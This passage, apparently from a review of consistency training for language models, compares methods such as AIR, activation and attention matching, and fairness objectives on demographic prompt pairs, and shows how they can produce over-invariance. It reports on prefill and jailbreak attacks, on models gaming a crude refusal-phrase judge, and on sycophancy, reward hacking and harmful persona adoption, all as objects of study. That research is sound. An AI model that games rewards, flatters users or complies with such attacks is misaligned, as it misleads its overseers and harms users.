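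| GRPO alone | 71.2 | 34.3 | 64.6 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| With symmetric penalty | 35.4 | 7.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| With AIR | 84.6 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |

On average, AIR raised group accuracy by 12.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of prompt and by 33.5 points on new ones. The symmetric penalty halved group accuracy on safety and cut it by almost four-fifths on moral questions. It also lowered accuracy on individual prompts, from 96.9% to 82.2% on safety and from 75.4% to 58.2% on moral questions.

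Levelling down would produce these losses, but the averages combine anchors with open-ended prompts, so they don't show directly that the anchors got worse. The maths results give some indirect support for levelling down. A program can mark most of the maths prompts, so the two kinds of prompt differ little in reliability, and the symmetric penalty did little harm there.

The researchers repeated the comparison with GSPO, a method closely related to GRPO. AIR again raised average group accuracy on new prompts, from 30.2% to 54.8%, but accuracy on new maths prompts fell from 54.9% to 51.3%.

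The paper also varies the weight on the AIR penalty. With a weight close to zero, the model was less consistent across versions of a prompt. With a very large weight, overall accuracy fell, and the paper suggests the penalty was suppressing differences the model should have kept. Protecting the anchor therefore doesn't prevent over-invariance.

In a further test, they replaced the judge with a crude rule that gave full reward to any open-ended answer containing a phrase typical of a refusal. The models trained with GRPO alone and with AIR both learned to earn this reward. When a proper judge graded the answers, the GRPO model did badly, but the AIR model still behaved safely because reliable rewards on the anchors had made up for the useless ones on the open-ended prompts.

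The paper also reports that AIR brought the model's internal representations of different versions of a prompt closer together. The average distance from the centre of each group fell from 86.5 to 71.5. This is weaker evidence of success, since the distance would also shrink if the model had discarded details it needed.

AIR works in both directions, so it also lowers an open-ended arm that scores better than its anchor. If the anchor's risk is 0.5 and the open-ended risk is 0.1, the penalty on its own moves the open-ended risk up to 0.5. Wang and colleagues intend this, because they take an unusually high open-ended score as a sign that the model is exploiting the judge. But if the open-ended answer really is better, AIR levels it down. That would be hard to justify for demographic prompt pairs, such as those Demir and colleagues use with GRPO, because neither arm is a natural anchor.

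### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

For sycophancy and jailbreaks, the model's answer to the clean prompt is a more natural reference point. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat that answer when the prompt hinted at a particular option. Training against one kind of hint reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks and reduced eight other kinds of bias by an average of 37%.

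Irpan and colleagues compared this approach, which matches the model's output, with one that matches its internal activations. The two reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching the output worked better against jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two more internal targets: the attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on earlier words, and the activations inside the MLP layers, which process each word separately.

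The experiments tested all four methods against sycophancy on five open models. Before training, a hint made the models noticeably more likely to choose the suggested answer. On new questions, matching attention removed 98% of this effect, matching activations 96%, and matching MLP activations 81%, while matching the output removed only 22%. General knowledge hardly changed, with every model staying within 1.6 percentage points of its original accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

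Other training runs reduced accuracy more. Matching one model's activations to train it against *prefill attacks*, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, lowered its MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%. Training against hostile feedback lowered accuracy from 78.6% to between 74.3% and 77.5%, but ordinary fine-tuning without any consistency term also lowered it to 74.8%. The paper's results contradict its claim that every model stayed within 0.02% of its original performance.

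The prefill experiment also shows how a penalty can be close to zero without the model having learned anything. A language model reads from left to right, so words at the start of its reply can't affect its activations over the prompt. Those activations are identical with and without the attack, so a penalty that compares them is satisfied before training starts and provides no training signal. Before training, the attacks raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points on one model and 36 on another. The increases were 46 and 36 points after training to match attention, and 50 and 80 after training to match activations. Only matching the output, which compares the model with and without the attack at the point where the attack takes effect, reduced both to zero.

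A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so developers also need to test harmless prompts to tell whether training worked. Another experiment in the same paper shows what can go wrong with these prompts.

The researchers placed biographical facts about a well-known person before a question. With 32 such facts, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma usually answered as that person, and its answers were often harmful if the person was a tyrant or a villain. The researchers then used only facts about Hitler to train the model to answer as if the facts weren't there. After this training, the model no longer took on any of the 44 identities in the test. The harmful answers disappeared, but the share of answers in which the model spoke as Marie Curie, Einstein or another of the 20 benign figures also fell from 97% to zero. Training on facts about Gandhi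 had the same effect.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that training on a single person had taught the model not to adopt any persona from biographical context. That is a good result for someone who only wants protection from harmful personas, but it is over-invariance for a teacher who wants pupils to interview Marie Curie. Matching MLP activations also eliminated every persona, but it lowered the safety score of answers in the benign cases from 90 to 60 out of 100. Matching attention was more selective about harm. It roughly halved both kinds of role-play, while the benign answers kept a safety score of 98.

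The experiment with hostile feedback had a similar side effect. Gemma tends to produce increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers, so the researchers trained it to reply as calmly as it would to the original question. After training to match outputs, the share of replies to everyday prompts that a judge model rated as highly distressed after 20 rejections fell from 62% to zero. But the trained model was more easily misled by bad arguments, and one measure of biased reasoning rose by 14 percentage points. The rejections in training contained no information, so training did not push the model to distinguish an empty objection from a misleading argument, or to argue back.

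### When the model already agrees on something bad

All of these methods assume that the model's own answer to a clean prompt is worth copying. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when it isn't. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 flawed models, and then applied seven consistency methods. Two match the model's output or activations across prompts. The other five have the model produce new training examples, for instance by keeping its most confident reply or revising a draft.

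The four kinds of misbehaviour were sycophancy, *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring), *emergent misalignment* (broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples) and reliance on misleading patterns in the data. The table shows the share of runs in which consistency training reduced each one, and the average change in percentage points for the two matching methods.

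| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell | Matching the output | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy usually rose and reward hacking usually fell. The increase in sycophancy from matching the output could be due to chance, but the increase from matching activations is too regular to be chance, since sycophancy fell in only 10% of those runs.

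The sycophantic models' training suggests a reason. The researchers trained them on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user was always right in training but sometimes wrong in the test. A model that confirms every proposal ignores the arithmetic and gives the same verdict however the user words the question, so pressure to be consistent doesn't change its behavior. Africa and Mani found that the sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large model responded to the same prompts, their outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

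Some of the decline in reward hacking may come from retraining on self-generated text rather than from agreement. In a control, the researchers trained models on a single reply of their own to each prompt, without selecting or comparing replies, and reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points on average. Sycophancy barely changed in the control, but it rose by 4.2 points when the model kept its most confident reply and by 7.8 points when it revised a draft. This suggests that selecting or revising replies strengthened sycophancy.

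The paper proves that keeping the highest-scoring of several replies makes a bad behaviour more common if replies that show it tend to score higher. For example, if 30% of replies are sycophantic and these always score highest, the best of three will be sycophantic about 66% of the time. But in most of the cases the researchers measured, the scores hardly predicted misbehaviour. The proof therefore describes one way selection could do harm, but doesn't fully explain the increase they observed.

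Irpan and colleagues found that the same two matching methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used models whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound, so copying those answers helped. In the UK study, many of the copied answers were already sycophantic. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models that had not already been trained as assistants, but barely changed it in those that had. The researchers therefore advise developers to deal with sycophancy before applying consistency training, and to repeat their safety tests afterwards. In their own tests on a separate benchmark of harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, average compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

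## Training experiments with demographic prompt pairs

Neither prompt in a demographic pair is a clean version whose output the model can learn to copy, so training has to compare the outputs for the two prompts with each other. Early work did this with text classifiers, which output a single score.

### Toxicity classifiers and asymmetric pairs

*Counterfactual logit pairing*, the method that Garg and colleagues used on their toxicity classifier, minimises

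Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E |g(x) − g(x′)|

Both sums run over the training comments. J is the ordinary loss for predicting a comment's label y, and g(x) is the logit of the predicted probability f(x). The comment x′ is a copy of x with each identity word, such as "gay" or "Muslim", swapped for another chosen at random.

The researchers trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with 35 identity words available for swapping. They then swapped the identity word in short comments from another forum and measured the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity.

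| Training | Gap on non-toxic comments | Gap on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.140 | 0.241 |
| Extra training on swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.155 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Penalty, λ = 1, on non-toxic comments only | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

With λ at 5, the classifier rated "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both 14% likely to be toxic. Blindness, the placeholder method, rated both 61%. Both methods treated the pair consistently, but a moderator using blindness who removed everything rated above 50% would delete two harmless sentences.

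Overall accuracy hardly changed. With every method, the classifier still had about a 96% chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. But among comments that mention a group, the methods that narrowed the gap correctly classified more of the harmless comments and fewer of the toxic ones.

Some of that loss came from what Garg and colleagues call *asymmetric counterfactuals*, the difference-required pairs of toxicity classification, in which swapping the group changes how toxic the comment is. The researchers had no list of these pairs, so as a rule of thumb they applied the penalty only to comments labelled non-toxic. An insult that works against only one group is toxic as written and harmless after most swaps, so excluding toxic comments should exclude most asymmetric pairs. A few remain, such as "black power", which is harmless, paired with "white power", which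 is not.

Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments made almost no difference. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the penalty made the network represent the identity words similarly. The network stores each word as a list of numbers. The average similarity between the lists for two identity words, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was 0.25 without a penalty, 0.87 with the full penalty at λ = 5, and 0.81 with the penalty on non-toxic comments alone. The network uses the same lists when it reads toxic comments, so if it stores "gay" and "straight" as nearly the same word, it can hardly tell them apart in an insult either.

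Some of this is harmless, because many toxic comments are toxic whichever group they name. Among test comments with identity words, the λ = 5 classifier missed 83 toxic ones that the unpenalised classifier had caught. One author judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The penalised classifier also caught 20 comments that the other had misclassified, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual. Over-invariance may therefore account for about a third of the new misses, based on one person's labels.

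The invariance hardly spread to words outside the list. On 12 held-out identity words, the gap on non-toxic comments was 0.091 without a penalty and 0.076 with λ at 5. The invariance did spread to contexts outside the penalty, so restricting a penalty to the right pairs doesn't ensure that its effects stay there. A modern language model represents a word differently depending on the text around it, which gives it more room to treat "woman" one way in a savings question and another way in a kidney question, but researchers have to test whether it does so.

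### Pairs for a chatbot

Demir and colleagues ran such a test at Meta in 2026. They used 2,582 prompt pairs, 1,636 about race and 946 about gender, drawn from a set of health conversations, two collections of general chatbot requests, and Wikidata entries on well-known people. A language model called Kimi K2.5 found the person each prompt was about and changed or added a description of their race or gender. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked that both versions were natural and answerable, and labelled the pair.

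The labelling policy favoured equal treatment. Positively framed requests were labelled invariance-required by default, and a difference-required label had to be supported by the specific content that would differ. Unclear cases were labelled either-way. Of the 1,144 pairs from health conversations, only 87 (about 8%) were labelled difference-required. If GPT-5.6 Sol missed a medically relevant difference, the pair would have entered training as one that should get equal answers, and the evaluation would have marked equal answers as correct.

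For an invariance-required pair, the policy tolerates a changed name or pronoun. The advice itself has to match, and so do its level of detail, its tone and what it assumes the person can do.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts whose conversations never refer to a person. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on invariance-required pairs, using Skywork as the reward model.

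That reward model was sensitive to race and gender. When Demir and colleagues gave it the same response under both prompts of a pair, it scored the response higher under the white prompt in 69% of race comparisons and under the male prompt in 74% of gender comparisons. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases. GRPO cancels a constant difference like this because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

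But responses also scored better under the prompt that had produced them. Having the white prompt added 0.331 points to a response written for a white user, but only 0.153 to one written for a black user. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching the user's race. The bonus for matching gender is about 0.15. GRPO doesn't cancel these bonuses, so ordinary training gives the model a small incentive to tailor its answers to race and gender even where they are irrelevant.

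### Four objectives

The four objectives differ in what they compare. Let x be the woman's prompt and x′ the man's, with responses y and y′. Three of the objectives use the reward model's score r, and two of those also use a rewriting rule τ that swaps words such as "she" and "he", or "black" and "white", and leaves the rest of the response unchanged.

*Response Matching* is the token-level penalty behind the uneven savings advice, added to the GRPO loss:

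L = L_GRPO + λ · E[ (1/|y|) Σ D(q_t, q′_t) ]

Here q_t and q′_t are the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, |y| is the length of the response, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Demir and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

*Reward Symmetrization* leaves the loss alone and changes the reward. Each response earns the average of its score under its own prompt and its score, after rewriting, under the other prompt:

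½ [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

Averaging an answer's scores under the two prompts in a pair lowers the reward for an answer that does well only for the group it addresses, but it doesn't penalise the difference between the scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

*Reward Expectation Matching* is the squared-difference penalty that can cause levelling down, with μ and μ′ as the arms' average scores:

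½ (μ − μ′)²

In training, this becomes a correction to each response's standardised GRPO reward. For a response with score s in an arm whose other responses average m, while the opposite arm averages m′, the correction is

−α (m − m′)(s − m)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.1 and the arms average 7 and 5. In the better arm, a response scoring 9 loses 0.4 and one scoring 5 gains 0.4. In the worse arm, the correction favours higher-scoring responses.

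In the better arm, the ordinary reward opposes the correction. If σ is the standard deviation of that arm's scores, the standardised reward is roughly (s − m)/σ, so the correction outweighs it only when α × (m − m′) × σ exceeds about 1. With σ at 2, m − m′ would have to exceed 5 points at α = 0.1, but only 2.5 points at α = 0.2.

Because scores under different prompts need not share a scale, *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* makes each comparison under a single prompt:

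½ ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²

The first half rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman, then checks whether their average score under the woman's prompt is as high as that of her own answers. If the reward model scores every response to a woman one point lower, both averages fall by one point and the difference between them stays the same.

This correction has a side effect on difference-required pairs. Suppose the kidney question has a different correct reading for each person, and the reward model scores a correct reading 8 and an incorrect one 4.

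| Behaviour | Reward Expectation Matching | Transformed version |
|---|---|---|
| Each person gets their own correct reading | 0 | 16 |
| Both people get the man's reading | 8 | 0 |

The untransformed penalty applies to attribute deletion, because the woman's answer scores worse than the man's. With the transformation, the penalty applies to the correct behaviour instead, because each answer gets worse when rewritten for the other person. Reward Symmetrization has a similar bias, since a correct reading for the woman would average 6 across the two prompts and a vague answer that scored 7 under both would earn more. An objective designed to remove unjustified tailoring doesn't distinguish it from justified tailoring, so the outcome depends heavily on the labels and on whether the effects stay within the labelled pairs.

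### Helpfulness and bias rose together

Before GRPO, the model treated the groups alike and was unhelpful. Ordinary GRPO raised both the reward and the bias. The researchers measured the reward on 725 prompts that have no human subject. They measured bias partly with DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which the model makes a consequential yes-or-no decision about someone. They compared the log odds of "yes" between groups, and ordinary GRPO had the largest gap of all the methods. It also had the lowest accuracy on the questions in Difference Awareness, a multiple-choice benchmark, that call for equal treatment.

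Three language models also scored the open-ended answers to invariance-required pairs on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same if the race or gender changed, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it made unprompted remarks about the person's group. Ordinary GRPO lowered all four scores. When asked how to help a black grandmother choose a Medicare plan, the resulting model wrote that the task needed "culturally competent" support and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". When the grandmother was white, it gave general guidance.

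All four objectives reached about the same reward as ordinary GRPO, so at the chosen settings they reduced general helpfulness only slightly. The judges scored the transformed objective highest. Response Matching did well on the multiple-choice tests but much worse in open-ended answers. Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotyping overall, but one model trained with it explained mortgages to a man in neutral terms and told a woman that fixed rates were a safer choice for women, citing lower incomes and career interruptions. None of the objectives brought the model back to its starting level of equal treatment.

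Demir and colleagues also trained with the transformed objective at three strengths, set by α. A larger α narrowed the DiscrimEval gap, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the judges' scores. A developer who chose α only to minimize the DiscrimEval gap would have picked the setting with the worst answer quality of the three.

The prompts used to measure reward aren't about anyone, so a model that had merely learned to ignore race and gender should have answered them as well as before. Since reward fell, the stronger penalty must have weakened the answers more generally. Levelling down could explain this, as could a correction that outweighed the ordinary reward, but the study doesn't distinguish between the two.

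These runs leave the risk of attribute deletion largely untested. The researchers took models trained only on invariance-required pairs and judged them only on other pairs of that kind, where a model that ignored race and gender completely would do well. In the BBQ benchmark, the model reads a short story and says which of two people, for example a black woman or a white man, did something, so it has to read the group labels to answer. When the story contained the answer, every trained model was more accurate than the starting model, so none had lost the ability to read the labels. This is only partial reassurance, because reading a label is much easier than knowing when advice should depend on it.

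### Penalising only the pairs that should match

Demir and colleagues addressed that question more directly in a second set of runs. They added difference-required pairs and prompts without a human subject to the training data. They applied Reward Symmetrization or the transformed objective to the invariance-required pairs and the ordinary GRPO reward to everything else. They never told the model how answers to the difference-required pairs should differ, because there are many good ways to differ.

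For these pairs, the judges used another set of criteria: whether the answer was judicious, whether its tone was appropriate, and whether it was improved by its use of the person's race or gender. To give more than a middling score on the last criterion, a judge had to name a specific claim or recommendation that made the answer better than one that ignored the attribute.

| Measure | GRPO alone | Reward Symmetrization | Transformed objective |
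|---|---|---|---|
| Judged quality on difference-required pairs | Fell | Stayed near the start | Stayed near the start |
| Benchmark questions that require a difference | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose | Accuracy below both others |
| Benchmark questions that require equal treatment | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell | Kept its early accuracy |
| DiscrimEval gap | Grew | Grew | Grew to the same level |

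Both penalised models outscored the model trained with ordinary GRPO on either-way pairs, which the models had not seen in training. They did so whether the judges used the criteria for equal answers or the criteria for different answers.

Demir and colleagues take these results to suggest that the model "learns the boundary between the two classes". The judges' scores partly support this. The penalised models used race and gender about as well as the model trained with GRPO alone, and better than the starting model. Training with GRPO alone weakened judgement and tone. But the overall score only stayed near that of the starting model, which is a low standard because the researchers themselves call that model unhelpful. The benchmark result for the transformed objective, which had done best on invariance, also counts against the claim.

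### Why the judges and the benchmark disagree

The simplest explanation is that training changed how readily the model singles out a group. The benchmark subset contains 1,121 questions that require a difference and 698 that require equal treatment, and each question lets the model pick one group, the other, or neither. A model that becomes slightly more inclined to answer "neither" on every question will score higher on the equal-treatment questions and lower on the difference-required ones. The transformed objective did better than ordinary GRPO on equal-treatment questions and worse on the others, which fits this explanation. Ordinary GRPO may have made the model less inclined to answer "neither", in which case its higher accuracy on difference-required questions doesn't prove better judgement.

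Separate accuracies can't settle this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the benchmark's second score, which combines the two kinds of question. The score is the number of difference-required questions on which the model picks the right group, divided by the sum of that number and the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks any group. With 100 questions of each kind, a model that picks the right group 60 times and wrongly picks a group 30 times has accuracies of 60% and 70%. A more reluctant model that picks the right group 40 times and wrongly picks a group 20 times has accuracies of 40% and 80%. Both have a combined score of 67%, so by this measure they distinguish the two kinds of question equally well. Demir and colleagues say their accuracy on equal-treatment questions corresponds to this score,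 but it is a different quantity.

Zhang and colleagues also propose that a model that has learned about a relevant difference might still answer "neither" because, when a fairness question is hard, models fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same. To test this, they had models decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before answering. They tried ten models on four datasets, including the one on affirmative action that Demir and colleagues used. They compared this two-step method with several one-step prompts, including one with worked examples from the same dataset. The two-step method had the highest accuracy on difference-required questions in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset.

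If the transformed objective strengthened this fallback rule, it would hurt single-letter answers more than answers several paragraphs long, which leave room to work out what matters. That would explain why the judges and the benchmark disagree. This is a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the models from the Meta study. Their two-step prompt might also raise accuracy partly by making models more likely to single out a group.

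The penalty's role is uncertain as well. Among the three strengths of the transformed objective, training with the weakest, α = 0.05, produced the lowest accuracy on difference-required questions. If a stronger penalty made the model use race and gender less, the strongest setting should have lowered accuracy the most. Variation between training runs could explain part of the result.

There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the judges. Each judge saw an answer without its counterpart from the other arm, and had to imagine what the other person would have been told. The three judges gave identical scores in 81% of ratings on invariance-required pairs and 72% on difference-required pairs. These figures overstate their agreement, because most ratings on the invariance-required pairs were near the top of the scale, where judges would often match by chance. *Weighted kappa*, which corrects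 for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.26 on invariance-required pairs and 0.39 on difference-required pairs. The researchers point out that taking the median of three judges and averaging over many answers reduces random error. It wouldn't correct for any preference for cautious, even-handed prose that all three judges shared.

The benchmark and the judged pairs also differ in subject. The benchmark covers occupations, legal differences and affirmative action, whereas the difference-required pairs include health questions and requests for lists of notable people. A model could get better at one and worse at the other. Someone building a medical chatbot could learn little from either result about whether the model still adjusts a kidney reading for sex.

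These results come from one model with four billion parameters and one reward model. The study covers only two attributes, with two values each, and leaves out age, which matters in much of medicine. The starting point was also unusual, since developers don't normally fine-tune a chatbot only on conversations without people in them. Spillover was nearly total in the toxicity classifiers, but this study shows that a model penalized on invariance-required pairs can still use race and gender in its longer answers. It doesn't establish that the model has learned when to use them.

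### Preference training and constant ratings

A different kind of training failed in a much cruder way. In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) asked models to rate teachers from transcripts of their lessons. Before each transcript they added a sentence about the teacher, such as that she had taught for over ten years or had no experience. The transcript was the same either way, so the rating should have been too. But telling the model about the teacher's formal education moved one rating by an average of 1.48 points on a seven-point scale.

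*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. In one version, the chosen response is what the model says without the added sentence, and the rejected response is what it says with it. For a transcript x, added sentence c, chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x,c) / π₀(y⁺|x,c)] − β log [π(y⁻|x,c) / π₀(y⁻|x,c)] )

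where π is the model's probability for a response, π₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant, and σ is the same squeezing function as in a reward model's loss. Only the comparison between the two responses matters. If the chosen response falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the loss improves although both have become less likely. The remaining probability can go anywhere, including to one rating that the model gives to every lesson.

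That is what happened in five of eight runs with DPO alone, which covered four models and two ways of choosing the preferred response. Nam and Demszky's remedy has the model write out its reasoning before the rating, uses that reasoning for the DPO pairs, and adds a supervised loss on scores from human experts. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on a rating of instructional support:

| Training | Shift from teacher's experience | Error | Rank correlation with experts |
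|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.51 | 0.21 |
| DPO towards expert scores | 0.00 | 2.93 | None (constant rating) |
| DPO towards the model's own neutral rating | 0.00 | 1.62 | None (constant rating) |
| DPO on reasoning, plus supervised loss | 0.04 | 1.80 | 0.23 |

The error column, which reports root mean squared error, would have misled a developer. A model that gave every teacher the same rating had a lower error than the model trained with the full method, probably because middling scores make up over 89% of the experts' labels. Only the rank correlation, which measures whether better lessons get higher ratings, reveals the problem with constant ratings.

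Across the four models, the full method reduced the shift by 84% on average, and none of the models ended up giving a constant rating. The method changed two things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the supervised loss contributed, although that loss is the part that ties ratings to the transcript. Most of the reported 52% average gain in rank correlation came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.21. The other three gained 0.02 or 0.03.

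The training used only sentences about experience. It carried over well to sentences about education and certification, but much less reliably to other cues. When someone claiming to be a teaching coach stated their own rating first, the shift in Qwen2.5-7B's ratings rose from 3.22 to 3.83 points.

Demir and colleagues cite this study as one that depends on a clean prompt, which it had. The expert scores also gave the model an incentive to keep using the transcript. But the sentence about the teacher was irrelevant in every test, so the results don't show whether the trained model would still use such information when it matters, such as when deciding what extra training to offer a first-year teacher.

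## Tests that catch too little sensitivity

A test like Nam and Demszky's, in which every pair of inputs should get the same answer, measures only how much the two answers differ. A constant policy, which gives the same answer to every input, therefore gets a perfect score.

### A hundred pairs

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of prompts, each with one version about a man and one about a woman. Half are like the savings question and half are like the kidney question. We give the test to three chatbots. The first tells everyone to consult a professional. The second gives good advice but ignores sex, so it interprets every kidney result using the formula for men. The third takes sex into account where it matters, with occasional mistakes.

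| Chatbot | Savings: replies match | Savings: replies match and are good | Kidneys: replies differ | Kidneys: both readings right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribute deletion | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 46 | 46 | 48 | 44 |

On the first column alone, the selective chatbot ranks last, with 92% against 100% for the other two, but it ranks first on the kidney pairs. Checking only that the replies differ isn't enough, because a chatbot that swapped the men's and women's formulas would score 50 in the third column and 0 in the fourth.

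A combined score for the two halves can hide the problem again. If we count the second and fourth columns, the chatbots score 0, 50 and 90 out of 100. But difference-required pairs usually make up far less than half of the total. They were about 8% of the pairs that Demir and colleagues built from health conversations. In a test with 92 savings pairs and 8 kidney pairs, the chatbot that ignores sex would score 92, and the selective one, with the same success rates as before, would score 91.7. Developers therefore need a separate score for each kind of pair.

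### Directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that includes both kinds of pair. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different place name in a complaint about an airline, and expects the same output. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change that should matter and specifies how the output should change. Neither test needs a labelled example, because the tester compares two outputs with each other. This saves labelling work, but a pair can pass even when both outputs are wrong.

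Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models, built on BERT and RoBERTa, that predict whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. Each was about 91% accurate on the standard test data.

| Change | Expected verdict | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a name in both questions | Same as before | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Replace a name in only one question | Not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |
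| Pair a question with its own paraphrase | Duplicates | 69.0% | 25.0% |

The second row tests for too little sensitivity. A model fails this test if it treats a question about what India thinks of Donald Trump as a duplicate of one about what India thinks of John Green. A model can't pass all three tests by always giving the same answer, because always answering "duplicates" would fail every case in the second row and always answering "not duplicates" would fail every case in the third.

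Other directional tests are easier to pass by ignoring the change to the input. To test software that rates how positive a text is, Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines and counted a failure if the rating rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial system failed 34.6% of the time. A system that gave every tweet the same rating would never fail, because only a rise counts as a failure. A directional test can catch over-invariance only if it specifies the correct new answer or requires the output to move by some minimum amount.

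### When the right answer changes and the output doesn't

Researchers who study image classifiers have a name for inputs that reveal this fault. The more familiar *adversarial example* is an image with a tiny, harmless alteration that leads a classifier to change its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined the opposite case, the *invariance-based adversarial example*. It is an altered input x* for which

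f(x*) = f(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

where f is the model's output and o is the correct answer, which in practice comes from people. The two kidney prompts fit this definition if a chatbot gives both people the same reading.

To find such images, the researchers built a network they could run backwards. It turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, used 1,000 of them to choose among 1,000 categories, and ignored the rest. The researchers combined the numbers it used from one photograph with the numbers it ignored from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. They found a similar failure in an ordinary network that they couldn't run backwards.

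These networks were trained without a consistency penalty. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute their over-invariance to the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using everything relevant. A developer who finds over-invariance after consistency training should therefore run the same test on the model from before that training, to see whether the penalty caused it.

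There is also evidence that training for invariance makes the fault worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied classifiers of handwritten digits that other researchers had trained to ignore small changes. They limited how far an altered image could be from the original, because otherwise any unrelated digit that the classifier mistook for an 8 could count as an altered 8. Within such a limit, changing only 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5.

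One digit classifier was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test images correctly, even after any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered images within that limit and asked people what they saw. Alterations made by an automated method changed people's answers for 37% of images, and alterations made by hand changed them for 88%. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. People still gave the original label to similar shares of the images (63% and 12%), as we would expect if the classifier almost never changed its answer. The guarantee held, but when the digit had really changed, keeping the original label was a mistake. Across the classifiers in the study, those that were more robust to small changes disagreed with people more often on these images.

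The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. A classifier trained to ignore only very small changes may still react to larger, harmless ones, but raising the limit will make it ignore some changes that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that choosing a better measure of size isn't an easy solution. A measure that always put images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits would already solve the classification task, since one could label any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

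The same holds for prompts. Replacing "man" with "woman" is an equally small edit in the savings question and the kidney question, so a limit on edit size can't separate the two questions. Someone who knows the subject well enough has to label the pairs.

### Requirements that nothing put to the test

Engineers who verify computer hardware have a systematic way to catch empty passes. They use a *model checker*, a program that determines whether a design meets a requirement in every possible run. A typical requirement is that every request is eventually granted. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out that a system meets this requirement *vacuously* if it never sends a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the problem to work from 1994, which called it "antecedent failure".

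*Vacuity checking* looks for such passes by altering the requirement and rechecking the system. For the example above, the altered requirement could be that no request ever occurs. If the system meets that too, its first pass doesn't show that it grants requests. More generally, if a system still passes after someone makes part of a requirement stricter, that part did not affect the original result.

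We can apply this to a consistency requirement by removing its conditions one at a time. The table compares an ideal selective chatbot with the two degenerate ones.

| Requirement | Constant policy | Attribute deletion | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
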